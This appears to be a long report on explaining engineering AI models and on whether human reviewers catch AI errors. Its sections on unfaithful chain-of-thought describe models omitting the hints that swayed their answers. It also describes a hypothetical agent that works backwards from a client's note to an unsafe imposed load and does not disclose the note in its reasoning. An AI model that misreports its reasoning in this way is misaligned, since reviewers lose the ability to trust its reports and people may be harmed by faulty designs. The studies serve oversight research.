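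Two methods can give different results without either being wrong. A 1% increase in span affects the sag about four times as much as a 1% increase in load. But the span's share of the 75.7% increase in sag was only about twice the load's, because the span grew by half the percentage that the load did. An engineer can use sensitivity to decide which input to control most tightly, while Shapley shares account for a change that has already happened. Higgs and colleagues also found in their tests that different families of methods address different questions.

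*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that surrogates with equally accurate predictions can rely on completely different inputs. An engineer who explains only one of them may learn more about that surrogate than about the structure. Running SHAP on the original solver would avoid this, but calculating each input's share of a prediction takes many runs, and engineers built the surrogate because the solver was slow.

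### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use models they can read from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A readable model might have only a few terms, or a rule that its prediction must rise when a certain input rises. Rudin reasons that an explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones.

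An explanation can also predict a model's answers correctly while being wrong about how the model reached them. Longer beams are usually deeper, so an explanation based on depth might predict the answers of a model that used only the span.

Engineers routinely use approximations knowing what they leave out. The bending-moment formula wL²/8, for example, ignores the stiffness of real bolted ends, and engineers know roughly when that matters. They seldom know what an explanation of a neural network leaves out or when the omission matters.

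Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose inputs have clear meanings, and cites a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s, and its most accurate models ended up being simple.

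Recent engineering results are less favourable to readable models, although the gap varies. In *Synergistic Regulation of Waste Glass Powder and Aggregate Packing Structure*, a linear formula accounted for 88% of the variation in cement mortar strength. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 93%. The typical error was about 1.3 N/mm² for the formula and 1.0 N/mm² for XGBoost. Many engineers would accept the larger error for a formula they could check by hand.

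The gap was much wider in *Explainable Machine Learning for Punching Shear and Post-Failure Integrity*, which concerns columns that punch through concrete slabs. On 214 test specimens, XGBoost was wrong by an average of 44 kN, compared with 106 kN for the American code formula and 173 kN for the European one, both without safety factors. This is good evidence that the model predicts the test results better than the codes do. But the comparison didn't include a new formula fitted to the same data, so a readable model might still come close to XGBoost's accuracy.

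### The price of obeying physics

A model can be readable and still be physically wrong. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, studied models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, usually towards a riverbank or another open edge. The data came from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The models had four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the open edge, slope, and shaking strength.

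Kumar wrote four rules that any sensible model should follow:

1. It should not predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
2. Stronger shaking should never reduce the predicted risk.
3. It should not predict sliding where a site is more than 2.5 km from an open edge and the shaking is weak.
4. The third rule should hold at least on flat ground.

For each rule, a solver either found an input that broke it or proved that there was none, much as the equivalence checker does for two versions of a chip. Kumar compared XGBoost with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs:

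| Model | Accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| Readable model | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| XGBoost with limits on direction | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| Readable model with limits on all four inputs | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

Making the model readable lowered its accuracy by only 2.4 points, but making it also obey three of the rules lowered it by another 13. Always predicting "no sliding" would be right 58% of the time, so the model lost much of its advantage over that simple guess. None of the 33 versions Kumar tried both obeyed all four rules and was more than 80% accurate.

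The model got worse when it obeyed physics, perhaps because the strength of shaking partly indicated where in Christchurch a site was, and therefore its soil, which was not an input. If so, a physically wrong pattern could improve predictions in Christchurch but mislead engineers in another city.

Explanations had mixed success in finding these faults. In earlier work that Kumar describes, Hsiao and colleagues found with SHAP that stronger shaking sometimes lowered an XGBoost model's predicted risk. With the readable model, they saw a dip in the curve for shaking and replaced it by hand, which lowered accuracy by about 10 points. But when Kumar applied SHAP to cases that broke the rules, the input responsible could rank last of the four, so an engineer who looked only at the top-ranked inputs would have missed it.

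### Recovering an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a formula instead of training a network. *Predicting flexural strength of hybrid FRP-steel reinforced beams using symbolic regression* describes the usual method. A program generates random expressions from the inputs, constants and operations such as + and ×, then selects and alters them over many rounds, as the Princeton program did with its pixel patterns. The researchers limited each formula to 30 symbols to keep it short.

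Given data on the sag of many beams, such a program might find

sag = 0.013 × w × L⁴ / (E × I)

This formula has 11 symbols, counting each operation as one, and its constant matches 5/384 to three decimal places. An engineer can see that the sag grows with the fourth power of the span and confirm that the units come out as a length, neither of which is visible in a network's weights.

Real problems rarely give such a neat result. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) warns that symbolic regression doesn't guarantee an interpretable formula, since a long expression full of arbitrary constants may be no clearer than a neural network. The paper also reports that the method has predicted better than other common readable models while keeping its formulas fairly small.

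*Dimensionally Consistent Formation Pressure Prediction from Borehole Sensing Data* presents an equation with consistent units that predicts the pressure of fluid in rock from measurements taken in a well. The equation was less accurate than XGBoost, but engineers can read it and see which numbers to adjust if it fails in a new place. On a new well, it initially explained less than 3% of the variation in pressure. After the researchers adjusted its constants using ten local measurements, its average error fell from 11.5% to 4.4%.

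Researchers can also fit a formula to the outputs of an existing network. Rudin's objection then applies, because the formula may not match the network everywhere. The easiest solution is to use the formula for the design and discard the network. The formula then only needs to predict how real structures behave, even if it doesn't match the network.

### Comparing models with physical laws

Several groups proposed in 2026 that engineers judge a model or its explanation against known physics. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certifiers to compare explanations with conservation laws, stability and known scaling rules. They also suggest testing how explanations change in extreme conditions and treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. They warn that explanations imitating human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding.

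Other proposals look inside the network. *LAWFUL* (2026) scores how closely a model follows a physical law as conditions change, then tries to find the internal parts responsible. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) tests whether the internal parts of networks trained with physical equations still correspond to known physical relationships as the networks predict further beyond the period covered by their training.

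Engineers can use the simplest version of this idea without special software. Increasing the span from 8 m to 12 m should multiply the sag by 1.5⁴, or about 5. If the surrogate's prediction only triples, the engineer would know it is wrong at 12 m without running the solver or examining the surrogate's weights.

That test works because the law for a beam is simple, but in that case an engineer hardly needs a surrogate. More general laws are useful for complicated designs. For instance, a passive radio structure can't send out more power than it receives, so when a signal enters port 1,

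|S₁₁|² + |S₂₁|² ≤ 1

If a network predicts amplitudes of 0.6 for the reflected wave and 0.9 for the transmitted one, their squares add up to 1.17. This exceeds the limit of 1, so the prediction is impossible. A prediction within the limit could still be wrong, because many pairs of numbers satisfy it.

Explanations also need to use terms that engineers know. Son, Sugiura and colleagues at the software company Siemens note in *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026) that the usual tools don't always connect their results to recognisable parts. They therefore built a network for car bodies around structural regions that engineers already discuss in design reviews. An engineer can more easily question a claim about a named region than one about a numbered mesh element, although a familiar name doesn't mean the claim reflects how the model reached its answer.

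### How a language model adds two numbers

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which may make its explanations seem more trustworthy than a list of shares. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested one such explanation by tracing what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59.

The model added the two numbers by several routes at once, not by the method children learn at school. One route estimated the sum at about 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

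When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but learned to do arithmetic by developing its own methods during training, so its explanations need not match its methods.

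In the same research, when the model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps described. On a harder problem, which needed the cosine of a large number, the model's written steps referred to a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it and wrote steps that led to it.

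This kind of tracing is still far from practical for engineers. Anthropic reports that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so the missing calculation might have happened somewhere the researchers couldn't see. A person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's log of 2,000 steps is much longer than that.

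### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Without looking inside a model, researchers can test whether its written reasoning shows how it reached an answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

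Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length was not a sign of honesty.

Newer models do better, but not consistently. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Different ways of classifying the same responses could change the measured rate by almost 13 percentage points, so small differences between models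 mean little.

Where an engineer looks for the explanation also matters. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a firm that saves only the final answer may lose the sentence that explains it.

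A model's stated reasoning can also be unfaithful without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found this on ordinary questions, partly by looking for contradictions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether beam A is stronger than beam B, then yes again when asked whether B is stronger than A, with a sensible-looking argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely.

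A model's answer sometimes seems to be partly settled before its reasoning begins. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers read a model's internal state before the model had written anything. Their predictions of whether the model would use a hint were as good as those of a language model that read the complete reasoning.

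Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Any short explanation omits most of what happened. When they tested three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They also applied other tests to the same texts, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the texts counted as faithful under these tests.

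The researchers also had the models write many explanations for each question. When a hint was attributed to a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in the formatting, the chance hardly rose. The objection is a good one, and it rules out treating every omission as a fabrication. It helps an engineer less, because engineers normally get one explanation and may need the fact it leaves out.

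### Checking the calculation as an argument

The model's account of how it added 36 and 59 was a false description of what it had done, but a sound argument that the sum is 95. Six plus nine is 15, which leaves 5 in the ones column and carries 1 to the tens column, where three plus five plus one is nine. Anyone can check these steps, and they would be correct even if the model had guessed the answer.

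The same is true of a structural calculation. Suppose an agent is sizing the 7 m floor beam, and the client's brief includes a note that an IPE 270 usually works on floors like this one. An IPE 270 is too small for the specified imposed load of 3.0 kN/m². An agent that worked backwards from the note might assume a load of 1.6 instead, which gives

1.35 × 3.5 + 1.5 × 1.6 = 7.125 kN/m²

With that load, the beam needs a plastic modulus of 476 cm³, and the IPE 270 has 484. The agent might never mention the client's note in its reasoning. But the engineer can reject the calculation without knowing that the note influenced the agent, just by comparing 1.6 with the specification.

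Checking the argument can also mean rejecting a correct answer. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in one step and then continue as if they had got it right. In their example, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter, so the final answer is right but the written steps don't support it. If an agent did this in a beam calculation, the engineer would have to correct the sheet before signing, even if the beam was strong enough.

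Some sentences in an agent's report can't be checked from the design alone because they are about what the agent did. "The section modulus is 628 cm³" is a claim only about the design, but "I checked the stairwell drawing and found a slab on both sides" is also a claim about the agent's work. The engineer can open the drawing to check the part about the building. To find out whether the agent opened it, they need the record of commands kept by the software that ran them, not the model's description of what it did.

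An agent's claims about its reasons are even harder to check. Suppose the agent reports that it chose plain steel over a composite beam because the client wants to be able to remove part of the slab later. An engineer can delete that request from the brief and run the agent several more times. If it still chooses plain steel every time, the request probably didn't determine the choice. This test isn't conclusive, because the agent may have had a second reason that was sufficient on its own. But the engineer can judge whether the client's request justifies plain steel, even if it didn't influence the agent's choice.

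## Do reviewing engineers notice when the AI is wrong?

Anyone who compares the agent's imposed load of 1.6 kN/m² with the specified 3.0 kN/m² will reject the calculation, but someone has to make that comparison. In a company survey, Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% of engineers said they verify every AI result, and 52% said they use rough hand calculations to catch mistakes.

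Experiments give less reassuring results. The researchers know where the errors are, so they can count how many people find them. No published experiment appears to have tested licensed engineers on an AI system's structural calculations. The closest evidence comes from programmers, engineering students and designers.

### Programmers who felt sure

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each to write six short functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the fault. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

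Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Some of them had tried to check, but they ran tests that could not have exposed the defect, or produced evidence of it and misread it. Similarly, a reviewer could carefully add up the column forces in the ten-storey office and still miss a beam that is free to twist, because that check cannot reveal it.

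Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that a slower review would have caught more. Other evidence suggests that time is a poor measure of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The study did not measure how many faults the reviewers found.

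Professionals also had trouble with a smaller task. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten AI-written assertions (statements that a program's output must satisfy). Half were wrong. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

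The hardest example was a function that lists the items two lists have in common. The wrong assertion failed if the first list contained the same item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. An error like this is easy to miss because the assertion works on the ordinary cases people think of first, much as the assumption about the slab works for most floor beams.

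The two experiments produced different results on whether expertise helps. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no sign that programming experience improved accuracy.

### Engineering problems and designs

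Engineering students did much better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). At Duke University, 38 students each reviewed four solutions by GPT-5.1, two in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, with one wrong solution in each pair. The students accepted wrong solutions 6 times out of 76 and rejected correct ones 16 times out of 76, so they were, if anything, too suspicious.

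| Experiment | Reviewers | AI output | Share with errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python programmers | Short functions | A third silent, a third visible | 39% of silent errors |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | Test assertions | Half | 49% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Answers to physics questions | Half | 92% |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Deutsch and Oca used short multiple-choice questions from introductory physics, which many of the students could solve themselves, and asked directly whether each answer was right. An engineer reviewing a 2,000-step log cannot redo every step and is under deadline pressure to approve the design. Students judged fewer answers correctly if they used AI more often, but the survey can't show whether AI use weakened their judgement or weaker students used it more.

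People can also do worse when AI helps them look for errors. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to find flaws in the written requirements for two simple video games. About half the requirements had a flaw, such as an ambiguous phrase or a number that contradicted another requirement. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it. They identified flaws less accurately with ChatGPT and did not save a significant amount of time. The students were novices using models from 2024 and 2025, so experienced engineers with current models might do better. But engineers who have a chatbot help them read a client's brief may also identify its flaws less accurately than they would alone.

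With inverse design, an engineer's sense of what a good shape looks like may not help. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), designers chose among AI-generated drones. They picked the best designs most reliably when they saw only performance figures. Their choices were less accurate when they also saw pictures or had more options to choose from. They preferred conventional, symmetrical shapes. An engineer who looks at an algorithm-shaped steel joint may likewise be judging how familiar it looks.

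Chip engineers have some reason to worry less about missing AI errors. Those interviewed for *Controlling Context* (2025) did not regard inaccuracy as a reason to avoid AI, since checking already takes more than half the effort of developing a chip. Their firms run simulations and formal proofs that work the same way however alert the engineer is, whereas the experiments above measure what happens when the last safeguard is one person reading.

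### Wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer and call it automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI rating that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the AI was right, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of cases correctly and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

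A more recent experiment seems to show a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw the AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They also corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. Time pressure did not make them switch to a wrong judgement more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further off.

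The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of them, the 38 reversals would be about a third of the cases where it could have misled anyone. The two experiments' results may therefore be closer than they look.

Professionals may still be less gullible than laboratory results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their own job found weak or no evidence of the bias. The radiologists are a worrying exception, because reading mammograms is part of their job.

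### When an explanation helps

Having the AI system explain itself may not solve this problem. The explanation may not be faithful, as the previous section described, and even a faithful one can make people agree with the system more without helping them catch more errors.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model. When the model was wrong, the help that came with its answer affected how many of them still got the question right:

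| What came with the wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Explanation only | 17.2% |
| Nothing | 21.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Sources only | 31.8% |

Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

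In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment describing them. On average, the comments didn't help. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, were the most troublesome. Programmers judged 54% of the assertions with incomplete comments correctly, compared with 63% of those with no comment. That gap could be due to chance, but programmers did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with exact ones, and incomplete comments made them more confident than no comment did. An agent's summary that lists bending, shear and deflection but omits twisting would be incomplete in the same way.

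In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of AI-written repairs to insecure software. They favoured repairs that were correct and made clear how they fixed the problem. Preferring clear repairs is sensible, but it gives persuasive tools an advantage. When the researchers falsely attributed one repair in each pair to a human, some participants switched to it, so they were partly judging the supposed author.

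Explanations do help in some experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. This would explain why sources worked better than explanations in the question-answering experiment, since readers can check an answer against a source, while an explanation may only add more claims to accept. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's similar argument that explanations rarely improve the joint performance of people and AI because they don't help people verify the answer.

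The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Even though the task was simple, they corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

Consider two ways for the agent to justify a floor load. It could write that 3.0 kN/m² is typical for modern offices, which a reviewer can only find plausible or implausible. Or it could write "3.0 kN/m², client's brief, page 4", which takes a minute to check. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance of an error, and that an error would cost 500 minutes of rework. The expected saving from a check is

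0.02 × 500 = 10 minutes

A reviewer who thinks only about rework will therefore open page 4 but won't spend half an hour tracing an assumption through the log. If a beam fails, the public loses far more than 500 minutes, so the firm shouldn't let the reviewer decide which checks are worth doing.

Making an AI's work easier to check does not always make reviewers' judgements more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in records of an agent's work. With the usual display of steps and summaries, they missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. If such a list includes "the slab restrains all beams", a reviewing engineer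 doesn't have to search for that assumption, but still has to doubt it and check the floor plan.

### Two hundred calculation packages

Even a good reviewer will let some errors through if there is enough to review. Suppose a firm's agent produces 200 calculation packages in a year, 2% of them have a serious defect, and the reviewer catches 70% of the defects. The number of faulty packages that pass is

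200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2

So about one faulty design a year is signed and released. If exactly four packages are faulty, the chance of catching them all is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. This can happen even when every reviewer is careful, and a 70% catch rate is better than the programmers achieved in two of the three experiments.

Now suppose AI lets the firm take on twice as much work with the same reviewer, who then has half as long for each package.

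| Packages | Defect rate | Defects caught | Faulty packages that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 70% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 2% | 70% | 2.4 |
| 400 | 2% | 50% | 4.0 |
| 400 | 1% | 50% | 2.0 |

In the last row, the agent is twice as reliable, but more faulty designs get through than before. The drop in catch rate from 70% to 50% is an assumption. Nobody has measured how workload affects a structural reviewer's catch rate, though a firm could measure this for its own reviewers.

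Improving the agent may also lower the catch rate. At a 2% defect rate, a reviewer sees about 49 sound packages for each faulty one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people monitoring for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for longer. In two of the experiments above, half of the answers were wrong, which probably kept participants more alert than reviewers in an office would be.

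Many organisations nevertheless depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that chooses a tool on accuracy alone may therefore misjudge how much review it will need.

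A second AI model could review the packages before the engineer does. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of faulty programs, a far smaller share than people accepted in any of these experiments. Asking the AI reviewers for an explanation and a repair as well as a verdict barely changed the share of faults they caught, but it gave developers the fault's location and a repair they could test. The AI reviewers also rejected 16% of sound programs. At those rates, a model that screened the 200 packages would flag all four faulty ones and about 31 sound ones. The engineer could then spend most of the review time on 35 packages instead of 200, as long as the false alarms didn't lead them to approve flagged packages without checking them properly.

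Those rates come from planted faults, not from errors the models would make themselves. Agreement between two models can also make the engineer less watchful. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions gave up a correct answer because of an AI only 1.7% of the time. The figure rose above 10% when the AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

### Losing the ability to check

All these catch rates depend on the reviewer being able to recognise the error. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, doubt that reviewers in chip design will keep that ability. The group, from Meta, New York University and Stanford, writes that students and designers "sometimes cannot explain why the solution the AI generated works". They also report many cases in which teams let AI produce both a design and its tests, although good practice keeps the two separate so that one misreading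 can't affect both.

They describe what they have seen but don't count how often it happens. Their account still deserves attention because a faulty chip is very expensive to fix after manufacture, so its makers have a strong reason to keep these safeguards. They add that much of a chip team's expertise is unwritten, such as why an engineer allowed an exception to a timing rule. Colleagues used to learn this through reviews and debugging. If AI does that work, the knowledge may be lost when the person who has it leaves.

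*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 26 students who wrote programs unaided with 29 who had AI help. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the unaided group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group. In a later test, 4% of the unaided group could not recall any line, compared with 41% of the AI group. Weaker recall matters for anyone who must answer questions about a design they signed, though it isn't a loss of skill.

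Results on skill itself point both ways. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several experiments:

- Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster.
- Contractor and Reyes tested 211 people and found the opposite. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week.
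- In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved performance at the time but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once the help was gone.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people used the AI. Those who asked it to explain concepts tended to keep their gains, while those who asked for finished text or solutions tended to do worse later. But people chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may simply have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who reasoned more on their own while AI was available improved more. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) cites an analysis of many studies in science and engineering education whose positive average effect disappeared after a correction for unpublished results. That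 average also combines such different uses of AI that it would not be very informative even without the correction.

Relying on AI can also lead engineers to rely on it more. Early in their projects, the software students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) checked AI-generated code lightly or not at all. When the code broke, they no longer understood it well enough to repair it, so they asked the AI again. When asked about verification, one student described consulting a second AI model.

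Nearly all of this concerns people who are still learning. An engineer who has designed floors by hand for twenty years may lose little by delegating the next one. Junior engineers are at greater risk, because they would normally become the reviewers of the 2040s by doing the work that agents now do. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from a panel of mechanical engineers, one of whom asks who will supply the knowledge that future AI systems need.

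### Estimates, planted errors and manual work

The easiest remedy is for reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* adds that such measures have not made people better at telling when to rely on the AI. A reviewer who only becomes more reluctant to accept the AI's answers will reject more right ones as well as more wrong ones. That may be worthwhile for a safety check, since a false alarm wastes an hour or two while a missed defect may kill people.

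*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for engineers to do their own analysis before seeing the AI's. An engineer who starts from an AI system's list of hazards tends to check the items on it and spend less time looking for missing ones. Siddique estimates, but did not measure, that checking the list takes 60 to 70% of the effort. The argument suggests that working out an expected number beforehand is not enough. An engineer who expected a beam about 300 mm deep would notice that an IPE 200, which is 200 mm deep, is too small, but they might not consider twisting unless they also listed the ways the beam could fail.

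The best evidence from engineers is a study of 20 mechanical designers by Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*. The designers used an inverse-design tool in Autodesk's Fusion 360 to shape an engine bracket. Some worked alone, and others had a voice assistant, secretly operated by a person, that asked them questions or had them sketch the forces on the part. Those with support produced more feasible designs, and sketching helped them work out the loads. Questions alone helped less when designers had already settled on a wrong assumption, and some designers relied too much on the assistant. Because the 20 designers were split among several kinds of support, the study can suggest which kinds to try but is too small to show how well they work.

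A firm can estimate how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, but the estimate will be rough. If a reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. For a more precise estimate, the firm would need to collect results for several years or pool them across reviewers. It would also have to keep a strict record of the planted errors and remove every one before the drawings leave the office.

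Planting errors is also meant to keep reviewers alert, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if alertness fades that fast, a firm would have to plant errors constantly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that people who saw more errors used the AI less, which is different from checking it better.

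Telling reviewers what they missed looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that went without feedback. A firm that plants errors should still show reviewers the ones they missed.

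Nobody appears to have tested whether rotating engineers through manual work preserves their ability to review, but indirect evidence favours the practice, especially for beginners. In Broccia and colleagues' experiment, students generally did better on their second inspection but improved less if they had used ChatGPT for the first. This suggests that junior engineers should do a task by hand before they delegate it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that tests without AI can distinguish those who learned with its help from those who let it replace their practice. A firm could test a reviewer in a similar way by having them design one floor without AI.

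If engineers did 20 of the 200 packages by hand and compared them with the agent's versions, only 0.4 of the agent's 20 would be faulty on average. The exercise would therefore catch few defects directly, and its value would be in what the engineers learned. Lee and colleagues argue that people can't judge an AI system's design decision if they have never struggled with that decision themselves. For example, an engineer who has designed the framing around a stairwell by hand has had to decide how to keep the beams beside it from twisting.

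## What evidence do certifiers accept when the derivation cannot be followed?

The signing engineer may be the last person to look closely at the floor beams of an ordinary office building, but offshore structures and aircraft must also satisfy an outside certifier. At sea this is usually a classification society, which publishes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and checks designs against them. In 2026 one such society approved the concept for a floating wind foundation that an AI agent had designed, although nobody could have explained every choice the agent's language model made.

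### A floating foundation for a 20 MW turbine

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, describe a system that connects a language model to ordinary engineering programs. The model first turns the owner's requirements, the sea conditions and the classification rules into a structured specification. After that it chooses which program to run next, and the programs do the physics:

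1. A modelling program lays out the space the foundation may occupy, starting from a published design such as OC4.
2. An optimiser runs a finite element analysis of that space. It removes elements that do little work and puts material back where the strain is high, until the overall stiffness hardly changes.
3. Another program enlarges the result. A turbine's power grows roughly with the area its blades sweep, so the first estimate multiplies the horizontal dimensions by the square root of the ratio of the two power ratings. OC4 carries a 5 MW turbine, so for 20 MW the factor is √(20/5) = 2.
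4. A second optimiser spends 100 rounds adjusting the diameters and wall thicknesses of the steel tubes to find the lightest foundation that stays within the limits.
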